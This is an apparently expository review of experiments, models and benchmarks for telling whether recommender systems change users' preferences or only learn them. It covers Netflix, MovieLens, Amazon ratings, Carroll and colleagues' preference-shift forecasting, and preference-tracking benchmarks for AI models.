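Live broadcasts provide another check, because the campaign did not affect how the platform recommends them. Treated users watched no more of them than the control group did. This suggests that the campaign did not make users more attached to the whole platform, but they could still have acquired a taste for short videos or a habit of watching them in bed. About half of the late-night effect remained a week after the campaign and a quarter after eight weeks. In another experiment, the effect of paying people to use their phones less also faded gradually, which the researchers attributed to habit. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would make people repeat what they already watched instead of shifting their feeds across many categories. However, people could form a habit of opening the app late at night while the recommender changes what they see there.

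Their theory also predicts the largest changes among users whose feeds had contained a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the recommender had the most left to learn about them. The estimates follow this pattern, but the differences between these users and the most exposed users are not statistically significant.

The experiment is good evidence that the campaign had lasting effects on use and feeds. The recommender probably learned from users' responses, but these data do not rule out a change in preferences. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out a stronger connection to the platform. They had no survey data, and they did not compare how the two groups responded to the same videos.

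### Randomising exposure at Netflix

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-week experiment in which Netflix randomly assigned users to eight groups of about a million people each. Netflix showed each group more of one kind of title, such as films or unscripted shows, in place of a random selection of other titles. Because the assignment was random, any difference in what the groups watched came from the difference in what Netflix showed them.

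The results show where viewing goes when Netflix recommends a title less often. For any title k, the diversion ratio is

rise in viewing of k / fall in viewing of the titles that Netflix showed less

Suppose Netflix recommends some films less, and the share of people who watch any of them on a given day falls from 10% to 8%. The share who watch a certain series rises from 1% to 1.5%, and the share who watch nothing on Netflix rises from 40% to 41%. Of the 2 percentage points the films lost, a quarter went to the series and half went to not watching Netflix.

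Zielnicki and colleagues used these ratios to check a choice model fitted to ordinary viewing records. In the model, a title's appeal is the user's taste for it plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it. To estimate the bonus, they assumed that recommendations are as good as random among users and titles that the recommender treats as similar. Netflix deliberately adds some random variation to its recommendations, which makes this assumption more plausible. The model's diversion ratios correlated at 0.86 with those from the experiment, which supports the assumption.

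They then used the model to compare two chances of watching a title: that of the people to whom Netflix recommends it, and that of an average user without the recommendation. The difference has three parts:

- Selection accounts for 51.3%. The people who got the recommendation were more likely to watch the title anyway.
- Exposure accounts for 6.8%. This is the effect that the recommendation would have on an average user.
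- Targeting accounts for 41.9%. Netflix recommends titles to people on whom the recommendation has a larger effect than it would on an average user.

Someone who attributed the whole difference to the recommendations would therefore be wrong about half of it.

The experiment shows how recommendations affect choices while people are seeing them, but people who watch more films because Netflix recommends more films may not have come to like films more. Netflix could test this by giving all eight groups the same recommendations after the five weeks and checking whether their viewing still differed. The model lets preferences vary with what a person has watched, but Zielnicki and colleagues were not trying to separate the effect of past viewing from lasting differences between people.

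### Asking what people expect

A recommendation can remind someone that a film exists, or it can persuade her that she would enjoy it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated these effects on MovieLens, a non-commercial site where people rate films and get recommendations. For each user, they listed the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings. They went down the list three films at a time and randomly assigned one of each three to each of these sets:

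- Control: the site neither asked about the film nor recommended it.
- Exposure only: a survey could show the film's poster and ask what rating the user expected to give it and how sure she was.
- Recommendation: the survey could ask the same questions, and the site could also recommend the film at the top of the home page, with its predicted rating.

The analysis covers 1,006 users over six months. Among groups of three films in which the site had asked about or recommended at least one, users watched 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the exposure-only films and 3.2% of the recommendation films. A looser measure of viewing, based only on when users rated films, gave 1.2%, 2.3% and 3.6%. The size of the exposure effect therefore depends heavily on the measure.

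Each user's films were randomly assigned to three sets, so a general change in taste can't explain differences between the sets. If a user lost interest in thrillers during the study, this would have affected thrillers in all three sets.

The site asked people about some of the same films on two successive visits. On average, recommending a film did not change how sure people were about it or bring their expected rating closer to the site's prediction. But it made people who had been very unsure slightly surer, and moved their expected rating about 0.06 stars closer to the prediction. The true effect may be larger, because the comparison leaves out anyone who watched the film between the two surveys. Recommending a film also raised the chance that someone would open its page from about 1% to almost 6%.

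In a later version of the study, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2024), Aridor and colleagues conclude that information matters more than exposure, particularly for less experienced consumers. But a recommended film could appear on the home page visit after visit, while other films appeared only in the survey, so some of the effect attributed to information could come from additional exposure.

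Questions like these can also help separate new information from a change in taste. If a user's expected ratings rise only for the westerns the site recommended, she has probably learned something about those films. If they rise as much for other westerns, she may have come to like westerns more.

### Barrier to exit

Researchers outside these companies usually can't randomise recommendations, and often have no record of what users saw. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, looked for signs of influence in public ratings of books on Amazon from 1998 to 2018. The study uses an index called "barrier to exit", which aims to measure how much effort it takes users to signal that their preferences have changed. The calculation has three steps:

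1. Multiply each rating a reader gives in a period by how well the book fits a category, such as thrillers, and add up the results. This gives the reader's score for thrillers.
2. Set an upper and a lower threshold at two standard deviations above and below the average of the reader's recent scores.
3. When the reader's score goes from above the upper threshold to below the lower one, add up the scores in between. The total is the barrier to exit.

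A reader's barrier is the sum of her scores on the way down, so scores of 9, 7 and 5 give a barrier of 21. If she had rated twice as many books with the same average score, her barrier would be 42, even if her interest had faded just as quickly. Rystrøm therefore adjusts for the number of ratings. After this adjustment, the barrier among roughly 50,000 readers rose by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over 20 years.

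The adjustment has a drawback, because having to give more ratings is much of what would make it hard to leave a category. What remains depends largely on how high the ratings are, how well the books fit the category and how much of the reader's activity is in that category. Besides Amazon's recommender, several things could have made the index rise:

- Readers became more generous with their ratings.
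- Newer books had more overlapping category labels, which would have made them seem to fit each category better.
- More thrillers came out, so people with a fading interest still came across some.
- The people who posted ratings changed as Amazon grew.
- Tastes faded more slowly for reasons unrelated to Amazon.
- There were few observations from the early years, so a handful of unusual readers could have tilted the trend.

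We cannot use the ratings to separate these explanations from the effect of the recommender, because nobody recorded what Amazon had recommended and no comparison group used a different recommender. The index also counts someone who reads four thrillers on holiday and none in the autumn as having changed preferences. If the recommender had kept some readers in a category for good, they would never have left it, so the index would miss the people the recommender had affected most.

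Rystrøm acknowledges that the study does not provide a "smoking gun" and suggests audits with fake accounts as one alternative. An account that follows a fixed script has no tastes, so if its feed narrows, the cause must lie in the platform. Such an audit can show what a recommender does, but not how real people respond to it.

### A procedure for telling them apart

Suppose a platform wants to know whether seeing more crime videos for three months makes people like them more. It randomly assigns some users to a feed with 40% crime videos and others to one with 20%.

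The platform should log every video each user sees, its position, and every click. Without a record of the videos shown, a researcher could mistake four clicks on 40 videos for more interest than two clicks on 20. Researchers also need these records to fit models that predict how preferences would shift under a new recommender. Storing them costs money and raises privacy concerns, because what someone scrolled past can be revealing.

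The platform should also hold the algorithm fixed for a random half of each group. It has to freeze each user's profile as well as the general model, or the feed will still adapt to her clicks. It must also keep out data from other users. Luo and colleagues warn that a shared recommender can pass on what it learns from treated users to the control group, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller. If clicks on crime still rise when the algorithm is fixed, better matching is not the reason. In the sleep-reminder experiment, the platform could have returned half of the treated users to their old profiles after the campaign. If their late-night use had then fallen to the control group's level, that would have been strong evidence that the updated profiles were responsible.

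The drawback is a less up-to-date feed. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate by simulation that returning to a standard recommendation method from about ten years earlier would reduce engagement on Netflix by 4%. Engagement may not fall noticeably on every site. MovieLens kept its sets of recommendable films fixed for six months, and Aridor and colleagues found no evidence that participants watched fewer films than people who had declined to take part.

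The most direct check is a common-item test, in which everyone is shown the same randomly selected videos. The platform can draw two sets from the same pool and show each person one set before the three months and the other after, so that nobody sees a video twice. Half of each group sees the sets in the opposite order, so the same videos are used at both times. The invented figures below assume that people click less often on random crime videos than on those the system picks for them.

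| What changed | Click rate on crime in the user's own feed | Click rate on crime in the common items |
|---|---|---|
| Only the number of crime videos | 10% → 10% | 6% → 6% |
| The system picks better crime videos | 10% → 15% | 6% → 6% |
| The user likes crime videos more | 10% → 15% | 6% → 9% |

Because everyone sees the same videos, the algorithm's selection cannot explain a difference between the groups. The surrounding videos could still affect how people respond to the shared ones, so the platform should show the shared videos in a separate session. Detecting a difference between click rates of 6% and 7% takes about 10,000 views in each group, or 500 people who each see 20 crime videos. In practice it takes more views, because one person's clicks tend to be similar. Each random video also replaces one that the user would probably have liked better. In Zielnicki and colleagues' simulation,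 making all recommendations random reduced engagement by 16%. If the loss is proportional, using 5% of recommendations for the test would reduce engagement by about 0.8%.

People might also click on more of the common crime videos because they have learned which channels are good. To check this, the platform can ask users how much they expect to enjoy each video, then have everyone watch the same clips in full and rate how much they enjoyed them. Changed beliefs are the more likely explanation if only expectations have risen, but a change of taste is more plausible if enjoyment has risen too. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) provides data on what users expected before they chose, which researchers can analyse alongside the site's ratings.

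Surveys lose participants, and they can change what they measure. MovieLens invited 4,572 people to its experiment, but the main analysis includes only 1,006. Asking about a film also made people slightly more likely to watch it. The survey should not display the system's predicted ratings, because *The Value of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that they can raise or lower the ratings people give to films they have already seen. Recalibration can also distort ratings of enjoyment, so the platform should compare those ratings with clicks on the common items.

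## Learning a model of preference change from interaction logs

A platform experiment measures an effect only after people have used the new feed. A company may want to know beforehand whether a recommender would change what its users like, and it often has long records of what it showed people and what they clicked. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to forecast the change from such records. The paper tests the method on simulated users, because nobody knows real users' true preferences.

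### From clicks to a hidden preference

The method has four parts:

- A hidden preference vector, uₜ, describes what the user likes at time t. Another list of numbers, x, describes the content of an item. Multiplying the matching entries and adding them up gives the item's value to the user.
- The slate, sₜ, is the set of items that the recommender shows.
- The choice model gives the probability of each choice from the preferences and the slate.
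- A neural network reads the user's past slates and choices and produces a belief about her next preferences, in the form of a probability for each possible vector.

For the choice model, Carroll and colleagues use a logit rule:

probability of choosing x ∝ share of x in the slate × e^(β × value of x)

The number β measures how reliably the user picks the item she values most. If β is zero, she picks at random, and if it is large, she nearly always picks that item.

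The network is trained on users' choices because the log doesn't record their preferences. The choice model uses the network's belief and the next slate to predict the next choice, and training adjusts the network until the choices users made get high probabilities. Carroll and colleagues assume that the choice model is known. They argue that without some such assumption, it would be too difficult to estimate the choice model together with users' hidden preferences and how those preferences change.

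### One update by hand

Suppose a slate is half crime videos and half cookery videos, and β is 1. A user either values the two equally or values crime 2 points more. The logit rule gives her a 50% probability of picking a crime video in the first case and 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%, in the second. We initially give each case a probability of 50%, so the predicted chance that she picks a crime video is 69%.

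She picks crime. The probability that she prefers crime is now

0.88 / (0.88 + 0.50) = 64%

Her tastes need not have changed, since we have only learned more about them. Suppose that 10% of users who value the two equally come to prefer crime after watching a crime video, and that nobody changes back. The probability that she will prefer crime at the next step is 64% plus 10% of the remaining 36%, or about 67%. About 14 points of the rise from 50% to 67% come from learning about her existing tastes, and fewer than 4 come from the chance that the video changed them.

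The network produces the 67% directly instead of taking these two steps separately, so researchers can check only the prediction that follows from it, a 76% chance that she picks crime again. A model without any preference change can make the same prediction. If 54% of users had preferred crime from the start, a first choice of crime would also raise the figure to 67%. The two models predict slightly different chances of crime as the first choice, 71% and 69%, but researchers would need thousands of users to detect that difference. Longer histories help tell the models apart, as they do in separating habit from lasting differences between people.

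### Simulating a recommender before anyone uses it

Once the network is trained, Carroll and colleagues use it to simulate each user's future under a new recommender:

1. Give the network the user's real history and obtain a belief about her next preferences.
2. Have the new recommender produce a slate.
3. Draw a simulated choice from the probabilities that the belief and the choice model imply.
4. Add the slate and the choice to her history as if they had really happened, and repeat from the first step until the date of interest.
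5. Run the whole simulation many times and average the results.

In the crime example, the recommender affects how often users with no preference watch crime videos, and so how many of them come to prefer crime. The table shows the forecast after ten choices, starting from 50%.

| Share of crime in the feed | Users who prefer crime after ten choices |
|---|---|
| 10% | 55% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 90% | 81% |

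Each simulated choice becomes part of the history for the next one, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. The forecast also starts from preferences that the old recommender may already have changed. To estimate what would have happened under a different recommender from the beginning, Carroll and colleagues train a second network to infer a user's initial preferences from her later choices, and a third to simulate forward from those preferences. These estimates were generally somewhat less accurate than the others.

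### What the logs have to contain

The logs need to record every slate, and the slates need to vary enough. If no past feed was more than half crime, the 81% in the table depends on the assumption that people respond to a feed of 90% crime as they did to feeds with less. They might get sick of it instead, and we couldn't tell that from the logs.

Carroll and colleagues trained their network on unusually varied data. They simulated 10,000 histories of ten choices each and used three-quarters of them for training. In half of the histories, the recommender picked at random among slates that each concentrated on one part of the content range. In the other half, it showed an even mix of all content 80% of the time. Logs from real recommenders are less varied, because these systems mostly show people what they already seem to like. In the theoretical model in *Influence of Recommender Systems on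 Users*, algorithms that rely more on what has worked so far, and explore less, can polarise users' preferences. Since less exploration also makes logs less varied, the systems that influence preferences most may leave the least informative logs.

Another condition is that the log includes whatever the recommender used to choose the slates. In Carroll and colleagues' set-up, the recommender uses only past slates and choices, which are all in the log. Suppose a real platform also uses search history, and starts showing crime videos to a woman who has been searching for crime novels. If the researcher's log leaves out the searches, the model may treat an interest she already had as an effect of the videos. Random variation in the recommendations, like that at Netflix, reduces this problem.

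### When position or boredom looks like a new taste

The choice model also has to be at least approximately right. Suppose a user values crime and cookery equally, but putting an item at the top of the page triples its odds of a click. The old recommender put each kind at the top half the time, so she clicked on crime 50% of the time. The new one always puts crime at the top, and her rate rises to 75%. Under a logit rule that ignores position, the estimated difference in value rises from 0 to ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.1 points, which looks like a new preference for crime even though she still values the two equally.

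Boredom can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose another user values crime videos 1 point more than cookery videos, so she normally picks crime 73% of the time. After she watches three crime videos in a row, boredom lowers the value of a fourth by 1.5 points. She now picks crime only 38% of the time, but by the next morning she is back to 73%. A model that doesn't allow for boredom will estimate that watching crime videos makes people like them less. An evening's boredom counts as a preference change under some definitions. But a company that wants to measure lasting tastes needs a model with a term for recent viewing, and logs that include the time of each choice so that they show the recovery.

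Carroll and colleagues tested their method with a wrong choice model, and its estimates remained close to the best possible ones. However, they only changed how β varied with a user's preferences, not the effects of position or boredom, and larger errors made the results worse. The wrong choice model also predicted held-out choices less well, so they suggest comparing models on held-out choices to find a better one. That works only if the models make different predictions. If crime has always been at the top of the page, a model in which the user strongly prefers crime and a model in which position strongly affects clicks will predict the same clicks.

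### Preferences and rationality

The difficulty goes beyond position and boredom. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann treat behaviour as depending on both what a person wants and a "planner", the way that person turns wants into actions. They show that any set of wants fits any behaviour if we choose the planner to match. In the logit rule, for example, only β multiplied by the difference in value affects the choice. All three users below pick crime 73% of the time.

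| β | Extra value of crime over cookery | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 |

The third user prefers cookery and systematically picks what she likes less. We would normally dismiss her as absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour is not enough to rule her out. Some plainly wrong explanations, such as that a person always acts against her own wants, are about as simple as any that fit.

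The same problem affects estimates of change. If a user's rate of picking crime rises from 73% to 88%, the product has doubled from 1 to 2. She may like crime twice as much as before, or she may like it as much as before and choose more carefully. Researchers who hold β constant will report a change of taste. Holding it constant may be reasonable, but the evidence for doing so has to come from outside the log, for example from experiments on how often people choose by mistake.

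Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that several beliefs about preferences may imply the same choices. They report that this caused no trouble in their experiments, where the form they chose for the beliefs was enough to recover good estimates. They could check the estimates because they had simulated the users. For real users, they suggest that a model can earn confidence by predicting behaviour well, but Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that even perfect predictions would not determine the users' preferences.

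### Baselines and distances

Suppose the forecasts are right, and 81% of users will prefer crime under the new feed. We need a baseline to say how much of this the recommender caused. Carroll and colleagues use two, one of which is the user's initial preferences. In the example, this baseline gives a shift of 31 points. They call it very crude, because people's preferences also change by themselves.

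The other baseline is how preferences would change under a recommender that shows random content, which they call "natural preference shifts". If a random feed is half crime, this baseline is 70% and the shift is 11 points. Ideally, they would compare with a person who could consider all the available content and had full control over how their own preferences developed. A random feed is their practical substitute. It removes the recommender's selection but still influences users, and in the example it leads 20% of them to prefer crime. It also depends on what content the platform has. If 90% of the videos are about crime, the preference changes caused by a feed of 90% crime are treated as natural.

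Carroll and colleagues then measure how far a recommender's effect departs from a baseline:

D = the sum over time of [value of the chosen item under the new preferences − value of the same item under the baseline preferences]

Suppose a user watches three crime videos, each worth 2 to her under the new recommender. With the preferences she would have had under a random feed, each would have been worth 1, so D is 6 − 3 = 3. A large D means that she is watching videos she would otherwise have valued less.

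D measures change only on the items that people choose, so it is not a distance in the usual sense. If the new feed also puts her off cookery but she never picks a cookery video, D stays at 3. D can also be negative, if the chosen items suit the baseline preferences better than the new preferences.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limits that do not depend on the chosen items. They compare the average preference state under a recommender or other AI system with the average under a baseline system at each time t, and call the gap Δ(t). The designer then sets two limits:

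- the sum of Δ(t) over the whole period must not exceed a budget, B
- Δ(t) must not exceed a cap, δ, at any time

In the crime example, the gap between the 90% feed and the random feed grows from 2 percentage points after one choice to about 10 after ten. With a cap of 12 points and a budget of 50, the feed never reaches the cap but exceeds the budget at the eighth choice. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the size of the gap. A sudden shift of 11 points would therefore pass, while a slow shift to 13 points would not. Comparing averages also misses changes in opposite directions, because they cancel out.

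Kanwal and Tran leave open the baseline, the measure of distance and both limits, and report no experiment. They say the right baseline depends on the setting, and might be a human tutor when evaluating an AI tutor. They add that a baseline without intervention suits cases of manipulation, but not cases where people would come to harm if left alone, as in addiction. When preferences cannot be observed, they suggest comparing what people would choose in one fixed situation. The common-item test makes a similar comparison with real users.

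### Results from simulated users

Carroll and colleagues represent each simulated user's preferences as a direction on a circle. These preferences start near 130 degrees, and users tend to adopt preferences that they expect their feed to satisfy. Users choose most consistently when their preferences are near 270 degrees, which makes it easier to show them things they value. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation this way to give a recommender a reason to move users toward 270 degrees.

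They compared three recommenders. The first was short-sighted and maximised the value of the next choice. The second used reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error, to maximise total value over time. The third also used reinforcement learning but was penalised for departing from the two baselines. The table shows the total value of the chosen items according to three sets of preferences.

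| Preferences used to judge the items | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender is the best when judged by users' current preferences, which ordinary measures of engagement reflect. But the items it led users to choose had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. Its D from the random baseline is 7.49 − (−1.09), or 8.58, compared with 3.70 for the short-sighted recommender and 0.71 for the penalised one. The penalised recommender has by far the highest sum, but Carroll and colleagues trained it to maximise that sum, so this result shows that the training worked but doesn't show that its users are better off.

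These figures come from the simulated users' true preferences. A company would have only a learned model. For the unpenalised long-term recommender, the model's estimates were 5.58 by current preferences and 2.05 by preferences under a random feed. That makes D only 3.53, less than half its true value, so the model underestimated the size of the shift even with the right choice model, complete logs and varied data. It still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, so it could have served as a warning.

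The model was better at forecasting how preferences would develop on average under the random feed. This was a fairly easy case, because much of the training data came from a recommender that usually showed the same even mix.

Real users differ from the simulated ones in many ways. The simulated users have to choose something from each slate, whereas a real user can close the app. Carroll and colleagues also expect real preferences to depend on beliefs about the world as well as beliefs about the feed, which might take a lot more data to learn.

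### Effects borrowed from psychology

Researchers can also start from known psychological effects instead of having a network find the pattern of change. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), Mihaela Curmei and colleagues build models on three of them:

- Mere exposure is a tendency to like things more after meeting them more often.
- Operant conditioning is a tendency to repeat behaviour that brings a reward.
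- Hedonic adaptation is a tendency for pleasure or displeasure to fade back towards its usual level.

These effects imply different patterns over time. Suppose a man gets a crime video every evening and finds the first one thrilling. If mere exposure dominates, he should like crime videos more each week, including ones he has not seen. If hedonic adaptation dominates, the thrill should wear off and his ratings should return to where they started. A network trained on clicks could fit either pattern without identifying the process that produced it.

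The psychological evidence is hard to apply to recommenders. Many experiments on mere exposure use meaningless stimuli that participants have not seen before, such as Japanese characters shown to people who cannot read them. Curmei and colleagues point out that such research is not directly informative about recommendations, and consider studies of advertisements and audiovisual content more relevant. They also find operant conditioning less straightforward to link to recommenders than the other two effects.

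A model with a built-in effect needs less data than a neural network, because the researcher only has to estimate how strong the effect is. The researcher can test whether the effect exists only if the estimate is allowed to be zero or negative, and even then an incorrect model of how people choose can distort the result.

### Tests with scripted changes

Several recent benchmarks test whether AI systems can keep up with changing preferences. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) contains six months of generated conversations for each of 360 simulated users. In one example, a user who likes philosophical questioning becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. The model being tested later has to choose among five replies, and one of the wrong ones usually suits the user's old preference.

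The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and a version of Gemini 4, answered 28.5% and 63.5% of a sample of 200 correctly. When they were given a shortened history, adding one sentence that stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, so they often failed to infer the change from the event. The 25 models averaged 25.1% on preferences that had changed and 27.9% on those that had not, so many of their errors have little to do with change.

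*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on tasks such as ordering food and booking travel for 56 invented users. Between tasks, some of the users' preferences appear, disappear or change, and the agent has to infer these changes from conversations and records of behaviour. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded about half the time. Models given the correct preferences did only slightly better, which suggests that applying preferences is a large part of the difficulty.

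A perfect score on either benchmark would show that a model can recover scripted preference changes. HorizonBench uses a language model to determine which preferences follow from a life event. Li and colleagues showed annotators the old preference and the conversation about the event, and a majority of three picked the scripted new preference in 52 of 60 cases. The scripts are therefore plausible, but people can agree on how a new chief executive's preferences should change and still be wrong about how they do change. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their constructed preferences and histories may not capture the full diversity of real behaviour.

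Language models can also simulate users. *SimUSER* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) gave 1,000 AI agents personalities and memories based on real people's rating histories. When the real person had rated half of the films on a list, the agents sorted the films into rated and unrated with 79% accuracy. Their behaviour also tracked the results of 55 past experiments on a real platform, where the main outcome was the number of pages people visited. Another language model rated the agents' behaviour on films 4.4 out of 5 for how human it seemed.

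These checks concern what people already liked and how long they browsed. To validate the agents as a model of preference change, researchers would have to give an agent and its human counterpart the same feed for some months and see whether their tastes changed in the same way. An agent might imitate the person well on the first day and then respond to the feed as no human would. Bougie and Watanabe advise against substituting such agents for real human input.

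### Repeated ratings from real people

The closest thing to an independent check is a survey of real people that Li and colleagues ran to make their simulation realistic. Over 13 weeks, 160 participants rated 52 everyday preferences seven times, on a seven-point scale. In each survey they also named a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. They rated the same six again in the next survey.

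Li and colleagues counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By this rule, 17.5% of 470 events changed preferences. The figure depends heavily on the threshold, rising to 45.7% at two points and falling to 6.6% at four. Random error could also account for much of it. If each rating had a 13% chance of moving three points by error alone, and the errors were independent, about 18% of events would be counted even if no preferences changed. Errors with a standard deviation of roughly 1.2 points in each rating would be enough to produce that 13% chance.

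Li and colleagues' data could be used to check this, because some of the planned events were delayed or cancelled. The main estimate leaves these events out. If ratings changed about as often when the planned event did not happen as when it did, the events were probably not the cause. The comparison would be imperfect, since a cancelled holiday may affect people too. The results may also not apply widely, because nearly all the participants were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

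Li and colleagues used these ratings to set how often and how much their simulated users change, but did not test a model learned from logs. To test Carroll and colleagues' method, researchers need to compare the change it infers from each person's clicks with the change in that person's ratings. That requires both a record of what a recommender showed each person, which the survey lacks, and repeated measures of the same person's preferences, which a platform's log lacks.
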